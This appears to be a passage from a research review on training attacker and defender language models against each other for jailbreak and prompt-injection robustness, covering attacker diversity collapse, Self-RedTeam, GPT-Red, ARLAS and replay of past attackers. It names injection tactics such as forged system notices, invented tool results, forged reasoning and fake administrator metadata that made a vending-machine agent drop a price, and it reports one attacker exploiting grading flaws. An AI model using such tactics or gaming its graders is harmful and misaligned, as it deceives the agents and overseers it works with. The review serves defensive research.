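| Successful attacks, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed sooner than the co-trained attacker, which suggests that the defender's adaptation did not cause the narrowing. By iteration 24, both attackers had lost about the same amount of variety, and the remaining difference of 0.033 was within the uncertainty. Defender updates delayed the collapse by about six iterations in this experiment but did not prevent it. Tava specified the iteration-12 comparison in advance but extended the runs after seeing the results, so the iteration-24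 comparison is exploratory.

The gap at iteration 12 may be partly due to chance, because each condition had only one run and this co-trained attacker was unusually varied. The three earlier co-training runs had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point. Averaging all four gives 0.763, which reduces the gap from 0.395 to 0.27. The frozen and co-trained runs also had identical settings for the first two iterations, before the first defender update, yet the attacker in the frozen run moved much further from its original word probabilities in its first two updates. It may therefore have started narrowing earlier for reasons unrelated to the frozen defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), another jailbreak study, found a clearer benefit from a changing defender, with variety equivalent to 4.6 equally used strategies,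 compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained alone.

### Why success pulls attacks together

Successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks from the first update on, and at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. GRPO reinforces the successful attacks, which steers the attacker toward a narrower set than the one it just produced. The 72 comparisons are far from independent, because they come from only three attackers, each compared repeatedly as it trained.

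Success also persisted from one iteration to the next. Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same request in the previous iteration. In iterations 2 to 12, new attacks whose match had succeeded did better than the others by 13 to 14 percentage points in all three runs, so an attacker that moves toward its earlier successes will keep collecting rewards. The advantage was about the same with a frozen defender and did not measurably shrink after defender updates. Those updates were small, about 12 optimization steps each, so heavier defender training might have changed the result.

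The narrowing is easiest to see in the attacks' openings. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% in iterations 21 to 24. In the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time. The others still succeeded 52% of the time, but the attacker had largely stopped using them, just as the attacker in the two-tactic example stops using invented tool results.

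The example also roughly matches the observed speed. In iterations 7 to 12, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 35% of the time and the others 21%, a ratio of 1.67, which later fell to 1.19. Multiplying the odds by 1.67 each round would produce the observed takeover in about 7 rounds, and multiplying by 1.19 would take about 22. The actual takeover took about 13 iterations. This is only a rough check, because the most common opening could change between iterations, and the attacker may have become better at whatever it wrote most often.

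Credits in the co-trained run changed as they would in the example. While the common opening was spreading, it received average credits of +0.07 to +0.28, and the alternatives received slightly negative ones. Once it dominated, its credits averaged near zero, while those of the alternatives averaged −0.12 to −0.18. This is partly because credits within a group always add up to zero, so the smaller side's average must be farther from zero.

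The attacker also came to use the same opening across different requests. The mean distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to 0.136, because the same weights produce the attacks on every request.

### Update size, selection and measurement

Halving the learning rate mostly slowed the attacker's learning, though it appeared at first to preserve diversity. At iteration 12 its attacks were as varied as before training, but only 16.3% of them worked. At checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks worked, retention averaged 0.71 with the halved rate and 0.87 in the ordinary co-trained run. Each average covers one to four checkpoints, so the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign here that a lower learning rate keeps an attacker more varied at the same level of success.

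Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from well over a thousand. This selection made little difference, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set. Attack length explains part of the measured decline. Among attacks of similar length, measured retention at iteration 24 was higher, at 0.68 in the co-trained run, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with the halved learning rate. Length accounts for about half the loss in the run with the halved rate.

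Tava concludes that the narrowing probably begins between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next attacks. Some attacks succeed more often, and a reward that counts only success makes them more common. The observations fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Tava did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. In the three earlier runs, tactics overrepresented among successes did not reliably make up a larger share of attacks in the next iteration. One of those runs also reversed the order derived in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, because its mix of tactic families became more even while attacks within each family grew more alike. However, Tava's families are broad, and one such as hypothetical framing could contain several competing strategies.

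All of Tava's evidence comes from one author and one pair of fairly small models. A single classifier labeled which attacks had succeeded, and nobody audited its labels, so the winning attacks' advantage could partly reflect the classifier's biases. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer some support, but their experiments also used AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5 attackers.

### Do injection attackers collapse in the same way?

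The closest measurement for an injection attacker is of token entropy. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model hardened against prompt injection. With standard GRPO, the attacker's entropy collapsed while its reward stayed near zero, and it succeeded in 5% of attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. Unlike in the jailbreak studies, the attacker became repetitive before it had found anything that worked well.

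Yin and colleagues attribute the attacker's collapse onto one kind of attack to how rarely its attacks succeed. If an injection works 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success and provide no training signal. A lone success in a group of G attacks earns a credit of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Training therefore pushes the attacker strongly toward whatever worked, even if it worked by luck.

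The scarcity of successes cannot fully explain the jailbreak results. In Tava's three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive credit in the first three updates but only 2% to 8% in the last three, yet the attacks kept narrowing.

Yin and colleagues added an entropy bonus and gave rare successes extra weight, up to five times the normal credit in one example setting. Together, the two changes raised the attacker's success rate from 5% to 87%. The entropy bonus alone raised it to 57%, and the extra weight alone raised it to 9%. The entropy bonus helped this attacker find injections that work, but the same kind of bonus made the already successful attacker in AdvGRPO less effective.

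Yin and colleagues measured entropy and success but not the variety of tactics, so these results do not show whether the improved attacker used many of them. The attacker trained on only 100 examples and still succeeded on 12 unfamiliar sets of tasks, but a single widely applicable tactic could also achieve that. The extra credit for rare successes could even speed up convergence on one tactic. Such convergence might help explain why training on PISmith's injections often produced a weaker defender than training on those of a less successful attacker.

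The tactic an injection attacker settles on probably depends on the defense. He et al. used an evolutionary search to find injections that evade four kinds of defense, and their examples exploit different weaknesses. One injection contains no commands and evades a classifier trained to spot them. Another poses as urgent data and evades a defense that marks retrieved text as data. Each is a single example, so they don't show how often a trained attacker would use these tactics or how far it would narrow.

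### What a change of reward would settle

The most direct test of whether attackers must narrow to succeed would train attackers that differ only in their reward, with several random seeds for each reward. One reward would depend on success alone, and the other would also favor attacks that differ from the rest of their group. If the second attacker stayed more varied at the same success rate, narrowing would not be necessary for success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) made a similar comparison, and a diversity term produced more varied successful attacks in one setting but made training collapse in another.

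A diversity reward could work without revealing what caused the narrowing. To test whether narrowing requires differences in success, researchers could shuffle the success labels within each group before calculating credits. No attack would then have a systematic advantage, so any remaining narrowing would have to come from chance or the update itself. Tava proposes measuring the probability of each attack in a fixed set before and after each update, which would show directly whether the update favors earlier winners.

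Researchers would also need to find out why those attacks win. They could use a second judge, checked against human judgments, to test whether the classifier favors a particular style. They could also run the same attacks against another defender to see whether the attacks exploit a weakness peculiar to Phi-4-mini. If they do, attackers trained against different defenders should settle on different attacks.

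## Does a changing or varied set of defenders keep the attacker varied?

In co-training, a tactic stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker needs another one to keep winning. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI writes that as the defenders become more robust, the attacker "is forced to discover stronger and more diverse attacks".

An attacker can keep changing tactics without ever using many at once. In the earlier two-tactic example, the attacker favored forged system notices over invented tool results by 58 to 1 after ten rounds. If the defender then learns to resist most forged notices, so that they work only 10% of the time while invented tool results still work 20% of the time, the odds in favor of forged notices halve every round. After six rounds the attacker uses the two tactics about equally, but after twelve, invented tool results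 make up about 99% of its attacks, so it is about as narrow as before. The switch happens only if the attacker still occasionally tries invented tool results.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

The most detailed measurements in favor of a changing defender come from Self-RedTeam, the jailbreak system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both roles, first rewriting a seed request to get past the defender's safeguards, then answering the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, the model reasons before it writes its output, and the other role can't see that reasoning. A judge model then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

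The defender gains points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and loses points in the opposite cases. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score for these outcomes. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, and the attacker tries to make those look dangerous so that the defender wrongly refuses. A defender that refused everything would lose points on that half. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless.

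The researchers compared this attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured with sentence embeddings. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. If the earlier effective counts of 1.9 and 4.6 tactics are exponentials of the entropy, they correspond to normalized entropies of 0.18 and 0.43.

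However, a changing defender was not enough by itself to keep the attacks diverse. Self-play without the private reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all, even though the defender was still learning.

The other attacker's collapse was also partly a change of goal rather than tactic. It kept turning unrelated seeds into requests about disinformation campaigns, and the faithfulness of its rewrites fell to around 60%. Embedding distance would show this as lost variety even if the attacker had kept all its tactics. The tactic labels are better evidence, though they come from a single model.

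### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem about where training would end. Let r be the defender's reward, from −1 to 1, for answering attack y_A with y_D. The attacker's policy π_A tries to minimize the average reward, and the defender's policy π_D tries to maximize it:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The theorem states that the equilibrium defender π_D* then answers every possible prompt safely:

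r(y_A, π_D*(y_A)) ≥ 0 for every y_A

The defender can always earn 0 by refusing, so its average at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt drew an answer worth less than 0, the attacker could gain by sending only that prompt, which would push the average below 0. Neither player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

This argument assumes that a refusal earns exactly 0, that the reward is negative whenever an answer is unsafe, and that the attacker can send any prompt. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which requires an attacker that would find a winning prompt if one existed. A collapsed attacker may stop searching long before that. In practice, Self-RedTeam's attacker only rewrites seeds, and training penalizes it for drifting far from the original model. The defender's reward for refusing a harmful request is also positive, not 0.

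*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee also allows a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no answer can earn more than 0. Refusing is then as good as any other reply, and no request can make a refusing defender earn less than 0, so neither side gains by changing. A defender that refuses everything can therefore be at equilibrium, as can one that answers every harmless request perfectly.

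Their analysis also implies that an attacker at equilibrium need not be varied. If the defender is perfectly safe, an attacker that always sends the same harmful request can be at equilibrium, because no other request would get a higher reward.

The objection about refusal applies to the idealized game, in which every refusal scores 0, but Self-RedTeam's training reward deducts points for refusing harmless requests. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests on XSTest, a benchmark of excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points after Self-RedTeam training, so the model was far from refusing everything.

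### Should attacker and defender share weights?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing one set of weights weakens the attacker. In a shared model, the combined update for both roles is proportional to

r × [∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)]

where ∇ log π(x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make x more likely. When the defender answers safely, r is positive, and the update makes the answer more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative and both effects reverse. Two separate models would receive the same pushes, each in its own weights. In a shared model, each push also alters the other role. A defender update with learning rate η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

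η × (gradient of attacker's objective · gradient of defender's objective)

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model drifts toward self-consistency, avoiding attacks it can already handle instead of discovering stronger ones. The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but not how much or in which direction. Self-RedTeam gives each role its own instructions and standardizes their credits separately, both of which may limit the problem.

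La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. They tested both systems' attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Attack success rate (share of requests) | Self-RedTeam attacker | Separate-adapter attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 35% |
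| Against the original Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 24% |
| Against the other system's 3B defender | 6% | 17% |
| Against the other system's 7B defender | 6% | 18% |

The separate attackers were stronger, but not clearly more varied. Their attacks shared less wording with one another (lower self-BLEU) at all three model sizes tested. The average similarity between embeddings rose from 0.281 to 0.310 at 3 billion parameters, fell from 0.242 to 0.201 at 7 billion, and barely changed at 14 billion. At the smallest size, the attacks were about four times as long, which makes both measures harder to compare. La Malfa and colleagues report no counts of tactics.

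The comparison also changes both whether the roles are separated and how much of the model is trained, because Self-RedTeam updates all of the model's weights while the alternative trains only small adapters. Training one adapter for both roles would have isolated the effect of separation. The alternative's advantage in defense shrank as models got larger, and at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam's defender did better on most tests with harmful requests.

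Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also argue for separate models in jailbreak training, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to do so is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also object to zero-sum rewards, under which an attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a safe reply to a harmful request nor a useful reply to a harmless one. Their system, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or evades a harmless one.

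They compared several versions of AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of prompts that drew harmful behavior, and the last gives the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

| Defender | HarmBench, adversarial | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
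| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% |
| AdvGame with preference training | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it separates the models, changes the game, and uses a different judge. It did only slightly better on HarmBench but much better on WildJailbreak. The last row also switches to a judge that compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, so separating the models cannot explain the whole gain.

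In another run, Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from learning to jailbreak, and the defender ended up less safe. They take this as a sign that training the attacker makes its attacks more diverse and challenging. The comparison covered rewards, safety and usefulness, so it is better evidence that the attacks become more challenging than that they become more diverse.

### GPT-Red: one attacker, many defenders

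GPT-Red is mainly an injection attacker, with some jailbreak training, and it faces a population of defenders that learn alongside it. OpenAI started it from the weights of GPT-5.5 and drew the defenders from a suite of its earlier models. Each round follows the co-training pattern described earlier, except that the training program also chooses which defender GPT-Red faces. The injection may go into, for example, an email body, a region of a web page or a local file. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at that location.

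GPT-Red then drafts attacks and tests them with a tool that runs each draft against the chosen defender. The tool returns the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and, often, the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can revise a draft repeatedly, or write a program that tests many variants, before it submits one. The training program discards the practice runs, and only the final attack counts toward the rewards.

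Programs and language models check each submitted attack for realism. GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and its text may have to match the tool's format or stay within a length limit. An image that replaces a document must keep the facts the user needs. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0. Without these checks, the attacker could converge on changes that no outsider could make, such as rewriting the search tool.

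For indirect injections, GPT-Red gets a reward when a valid attack achieves the goal, and the defender gets one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule from the system or developer, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red is trained to raise a score for how close the answer comes to being maximally harmful, and the defender is trained to lower it.

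An attacker can also converge on exploiting flaws in the grading. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the attacker specialized in short, oddly formatted attacks that exploited ambiguities in the rules or the grading program. A larger population of defenders does little to prevent this, because a grading error can make an attack count as a success against any of them.

### When a population of defenders rewards variety

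A population can give the attacker a reason to keep several tactics at the same time. Suppose GPT-Red faces two defenders equally often, with these success rates:

| Tactic | Defender A | Defender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged system notice | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Invented tool result | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Whichever works better on the defender | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An attacker that always uses the same tactic succeeds 22.5% of the time, while one that identifies the defender it faces and chooses its tactic accordingly succeeds 40% of the time. GPT-Red can identify the defender because it tests drafts before submitting. An attacker that couldn't test drafts would gain nothing from keeping both tactics.

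But if some other tactic worked 45% of the time on both defenders, the attacker would do best to use only that one. The population therefore encourages variety only if the defenders have different weaknesses and no larger weakness in common. They may well share such a weakness. GPT-Red learned to forge text resembling the defender's own reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues found that this worked reliably on a wide range of models.

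The attacker in the table also uses only one tactic against each defender. A defender that trained only on attacks written for it would still train on a narrow set, so the benefit depends on pooling attacks written for different defenders.

### What OpenAI measured

The evidence that varied defenders keep GPT-Red varied ranges from measurements to plain assertion.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers trained against one learning defender often collapse | Reported from preliminary runs, without figures |
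| Attackers trained alone against a defender are more prone to collapse than those in self-play | Reported, without figures |
| Attacks found for one defender do not always work on others | Measured with nine frozen defenders |
| Later attackers are better than earlier ones at beating all versions of the defender | Measured across checkpoints |
| GPT-Red writes varied attacks even within one environment | The researchers' reading of samples |
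| More robust defenders force the attacker to diversify | Asserted |

The collapse against a single learning defender matters most for injection training. In those runs, the attacker often narrowed its attacks even though the defender was adapting. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness.

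Wallace and colleagues' test with nine frozen defenders only partly supports this. They tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight, and some failed. This suggests that the attacker adapted to its target, but two attacks can use the same tactic and differ in a detail that matters to only one defender. Chance also plays a part, since an attack with a 30% chance of working on any defender would fail 70% of the time when retried, even on its original target. They describe no matching test for an attacker trained against a single defender, so the result cannot show how much the other eight contributed.

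In the checkpoint comparison, from a direct-injection task, later attackers beat earlier defenders, which shows that the attacker did not merely forget old skills as it acquired new ones. Simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early in training, and forged reasoning appeared later. But the comparison does not show that the attacks stayed varied, because later attackers would also beat earlier defenders if they had all settled on one very effective tactic.

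OpenAI's test sets are also consistent with the claim that more defenders produce more variety. Three of them come from attackers that each specialized in one kind of attack: forged reasoning, fake conversations that override the system's instructions, or the oddly formatted attacks already mentioned. A separate set comes from an attacker that faced ten strong defenders, although the runs may have differed in other ways.

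### One versatile attacker or many specialists?

Wallace and colleagues want a single attacker that can produce many kinds of attack for the same goal. A developer could then use a lot of computation to train a defender against it, without building and maintaining a collection of specialized attackers. They also want it to work on new models and products without retraining. GPT-Red responds well to examples or general guidance about which strategy to use, so a developer could prompt it to use a neglected tactic.

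Relying on a single attacker is risky because every attack comes from the same weights. If that attacker collapses, all the attacks the defender sees become less varied. With several specialists, the others can continue if one stops producing useful attacks. OpenAI has not reported comparing GPT-Red with a group of specialists trained with the same total computation.

In OpenAI's replica of an indirect-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of that gap comes from testing drafts against the defender. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it couldn't query the defender and did much better when it could. GPT-Red also got a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to lower the price of an expensive item to $0.50, using invented metadata that made its message appear to come from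 an administrator.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of forged-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks in the contest data, after a person corrected one grading error. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and scenarios excluded from training.

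These figures don't show how much the population of defenders contributed, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its injection training. OpenAI also reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from an attacker that was itself trained against a single defender.

### Why a changing defender may only delay collapse

Tava's jailbreak experiments, in which defender updates delayed the attacker's collapse but did not prevent it, appear to conflict with Self-RedTeam's.

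One possible explanation is that the defenders improved by different amounts. Tava's defender made only small updates, and attacks that had worked before kept their advantage, so training did little to move the attacker away from them. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender learned. A changing defender can end a tactic's dominance only if it removes that tactic's advantage while the attacker still produces alternatives.

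Self-RedTeam's attackers may instead have stayed varied because they learned less. In Tava's run with a halved learning rate, the attacker learned less and also narrowed less. The 18% and 9% success rates that La Malfa and colleagues measured suggest that Self-RedTeam's attackers were fairly weak even against the original models, so some of their variety may come from attacks that fail. This is only a suspicion, because the diversity and success figures come from different experiments. Researchers could check it by comparing the two kinds of attacker at checkpoints where they succeed equally often against the same defender.

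For prompt injection, the most informative experiment would train the same attacker separately against one frozen defender, one learning defender, several frozen defenders and several learning defenders, then compare how many tactics work in each case when overall success rates are equal. Wallace and colleagues describe runs of all four kinds, but they report no common measure of how varied the resulting attacks were.

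## Why train against attackers from the past, and what has it achieved?

A defender can lose its resistance to attacks it no longer trains on. In the earlier two-tactic example, the attacker switched from forged system notices to invented tool results once the defender had learned to resist the notices. While the defender trains on invented tool results, its resistance to forged notices fades, and the attacker can go back to them. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without making the defender any harder to attack. Replaying saved attackers during training could break it.

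### A cycle with three tactics

A simple model shows what the defender could gain. The attacker has three tactics: forged system notices, invented tool results and false confirmations from the user. Let a_k be the share of the defender's recent training that goes to tactic k, which I will call attention, and let the tactic's success rate be

s_k = 0.6 − 0.5 × a_k

A tactic works 60% of the time if the defender gives it no attention and 10% of the time if the defender gives it all its attention. The attacker uses whichever tactic works best.

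| Attention to notices / tool results / confirmations | Success rates | Attacker's best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 10% / 60% / 60% | 60% |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 60% / 10% / 60% | 60% |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 35% / 35% / 60% | 60% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 43% / 43% / 43% | 43% |

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker focuses on one tactic at a time, so the attacker always has another tactic that succeeds 60% of the time. If the defender instead focuses equally on all the tactics, the attacker's best success rate falls to about 43%.

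The three success rates average 43% in every row. In this model, replay removes the defender's weakest points without improving its average performance, so researchers who report only the average over tactics would see no benefit. Replay can also look harmful during training, because the latest attacker succeeds 43% of the time instead of 10%.

The model also assumes that the defender completely forgets any tactic it stops practising. If the defender stayed resistant to old tactics, it could learn the three one after another, and replay would only slow it down. Researchers can measure how much a real defender forgets by testing it against attackers saved earlier in the same run.

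### From fictitious play to the hall of fame

The idea of training against past opponents comes from game theory. In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that ordinary self-play can get stuck in cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against a uniform mixture of all past policies avoids this, and in a two-player zero-sum game the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

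This guarantee covers the mixture, not the latest player. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, the best reply is to play paper every time. That wins 40% of games and loses 25% against the same mix, but loses every game if the opponent switches to scissors. A developer normally releases only the last defender, so the theorem does not show that the released model is safe from a new attacker.

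In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) applied a similar idea to evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones from the best. When two populations evolve by competing, each can lose its ability to beat opponents that have disappeared from the other. Their "hall of fame" saves good individuals from earlier generations so that later ones still have to compete with them. They tested it, along with a method for choosing a strong and varied set of opponents, on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

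### Which past attacker should the defender face?

Training against a pool of attackers requires a rule for choosing among them. A uniform rule gives every attacker the same chance of being chosen. A recent-weighted rule favors newer attackers, and a difficulty-weighted rule favors those that still beat the defender.

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Vinyals and colleagues built, uses difficulty. Its main agents choose opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play, in which an opponent's probability is proportional to its win rate against the agent. Applied to a pool of attackers with success rates w_1 to w_n against the current defender, the rule is

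probability of choosing attacker i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_n)

The table compares the three rules for a pool of three attackers. Its recent-weighted rule makes each attacker half as likely to be chosen as the next newer one.

| Attacker | Current success rate | Uniform | Recent-weighted | Difficulty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 33% | 14% | 62.5% |
| Middle | 10% | 33% | 29% | 12.5% |
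| Newest | 20% | 33% | 57% | 25% |

The defender has lost most of its resistance to the oldest attacker. The recent-weighted rule gives that attacker the fewest episodes, while AlphaStar's rule gives it the most. If practice then lowers that attacker's success rate to 10%, the probabilities of selecting the three attackers under AlphaStar's rule become 25%, 25% and 50%, and most of the extra practice goes to the other two.

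Proportional weighting doesn't necessarily minimize the attacker's best success rate. If forged notices in the three-tactic model start with a success rate of 80% instead of 60%, equal attention lowers it to 63%. Attention proportional to success settles at 40% for notices and 30% for each of the other tactics, and notices still work 60% of the time. The best split is 60% for notices and 20% for each of the others, which lowers the success rate of all three tactics to 50%.

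AlphaStar's rule also needs up-to-date success rates. An attacker whose measured rate is zero is never chosen, so if the defender later becomes vulnerable to it again, only separate tests would reveal the problem. Giving every attacker a small minimum probability would solve this with little extra compute.

Vinyals and colleagues mix past opponents with current ones. With a fixed probability, a main agent plays a current main agent instead of a past opponent, which restores the fast learning of ordinary self-play. They also train opponents that specialize in finding weaknesses. Their ablations measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Ordinary self-play produced strong agents, but they forgot more. The equivalent measure for injection would be the highest success rate of any saved attacker against the current defender.

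Evidence from StarCraft supports training against past opponents, but it doesn't show how much this helps in prompt-injection training. AlphaStar trained for 44 days and created almost 900 distinct players, whose win rates showed clearly who beat whom. A language-model defender trained for 15 iterations may not train long enough to go through a full cycle of strategies.

### How ARLAS uses its pool

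ARLAS applies uniform replay to prompt injection. In each episode, the defender faces an attacker drawn at random from all iterations so far, including the current one. The attacker trains only against the newest defender. Wang and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that the attacker would look for new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated defenders. The attacker may forget old tactics, but its saved checkpoints can still produce them.

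A uniform draw gives the newest attacker less and less practice time. At iteration 15 it receives 1/15 of the defender's episodes, or 6.7%. If every iteration has the same number of episodes, the first attacker's total over the run is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.32 iterations' worth

which is 22% of all the defender's episodes. The fifteenth attacker gets 0.4%. The five oldest attackers together account for 68%, and the five newest for 7%.

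This is a strange allocation, because Wang and colleagues found that later attackers were stronger. It may help explain why, when they paired attackers and defenders from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded more often at later stages. The attacker may also have learned faster than the defender. At iteration 15, reserving half of the episodes for the newest attacker, as in AlphaStar's ablations, would leave 3.6% for each of the other 14.

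Random opponents also make the defender's credits noisier. ARLAS runs 16 episodes of each task and uses GRPO to compare their rewards, but it draws a separate attacker for each episode. Suppose half the attackers succeed 10% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and the defender fails only when an attack succeeds. The defender would then win 70% of episodes overall, and its average credit would be +0.44 against the weak attackers and −0.44 against the strong ones, regardless of how well it played. These differences average out over many episodes, but comparing only episodes with the same attacker would remove them.

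### What happened on BrowserGym

Wang and colleagues trained and tested the models on BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks that presents pages as simplified text. They put invented private data, such as a password, in the defender's prompt. The defender could take at most five actions, and before each one the attacker could add text at a random line of the page. An attack succeeded if the defender entered any of the private data into its tools.

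They compared ARLAS with four alternatives:

- ARLAS without the pool pairs the newest attacker with the newest defender.
- ARLAS without adversarial learning trains the defender only to complete tasks.
- Automated red-teaming (ART) uses a fixed attacker, which revises its injections with suggestions from a fixed critic. Only the defender learns.
- SPAG, a method that Cheng and colleagues developed in 2024 to improve reasoning through a two-player word game, also pairs the newest models. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from episodes collected beforehand.

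They then tested each method's final defender against each method's final attacker on unfamiliar tasks, starting from Gemma3 12B. The ARLAS defender leaked data least often against every attacker, and the ARLAS attacker was the most successful. The defender trained without the pool was safer than the original model but only about as safe as ART's. Training on tasks alone gave no protection. The ARLAS defender was also among the best at completing tasks, and when not under attack, it did about as well as the model trained only on tasks.

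The comparison with and without the pool is the most direct evidence for replay in injection training, but it doesn't establish that the pool worked by preventing forgetting. The two runs produced different attackers as well as different defenders, and the ARLAS defender may have become safer because it trained against stronger attacks. Both explanations may be true, since a defender that keeps its old skills forces the attacker to find new attacks.

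Wang and colleagues also tested ARLAS defenders and attackers from several stages of training against each other. With Gemma3 12B, later defenders leaked less to every attacker, so there was no sign of forgetting. With Qwen3 14B, the leak rate didn't fall steadily, which they attribute to how rarely the original model leaked. They don't report this test for the version without the pool. If that defender had become worse against its own early attackers, the result would have been direct evidence of the cycle that replay is supposed to prevent.

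They also do not compare the variety of attacks with and without the pool, and the cumulative distance they report can rise even if each attacker uses only one tactic.

### What a one-point gap on AgentDojo can support

The same defenders were also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle office work, banking, travel and chat. The ± values are standard errors over three training runs.

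| Gemma3 12B defender | Attack success rate (share of episodes) | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% ± 0.1 | 25.8% ± 0.1 |
| SPAG | 5.4% ± 0.0 | 26.2% ± 1.0 |
| ART | 6.5% ± 0.1 | 25.7% ± 1.0 |
| ARLAS without the pool | 6.6% ± 0.1 | 23.5% ± 1.5 |
| ARLAS without adversarial learning | 8.0% ± 0.0 | 21.4% ± 1.3 |

The pool lowered attack success by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, so variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. The standard error also does not account for the choice of test scenarios. If the test had 600 scenarios, 1.2 points would be about seven successful attacks, and a few related scenarios could account for much of the gap. Comparing the results scenario by scenario would show whether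 they did.

The gap is also small in practice, since the defender trained with the pool still fell for about four attacks for every five that worked without it. The pool looks more useful when compared with training only on tasks, which raised the attack success rate to 8.0%. Training against the latest attacker lowered that rate by 1.4 points, and using the pool lowered it by another 1.2. The pool therefore nearly doubled the benefit of adversarial training, but much of that benefit came from reversing harm done by the task training.

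The tie with SPAG is a bigger problem for the argument. Wang and colleagues conclude that a population of attackers is critical to robustness and generalization, yet SPAG reached 5.4% without one. The tie shows that a defender can reach this result without a pool, but not that the pool was useless in ARLAS, because SPAG's different learning objective may have helped SPAG in some other way. Wang and colleagues report no run that adds a pool to SPAG, which would have tested whether the two benefits add up.

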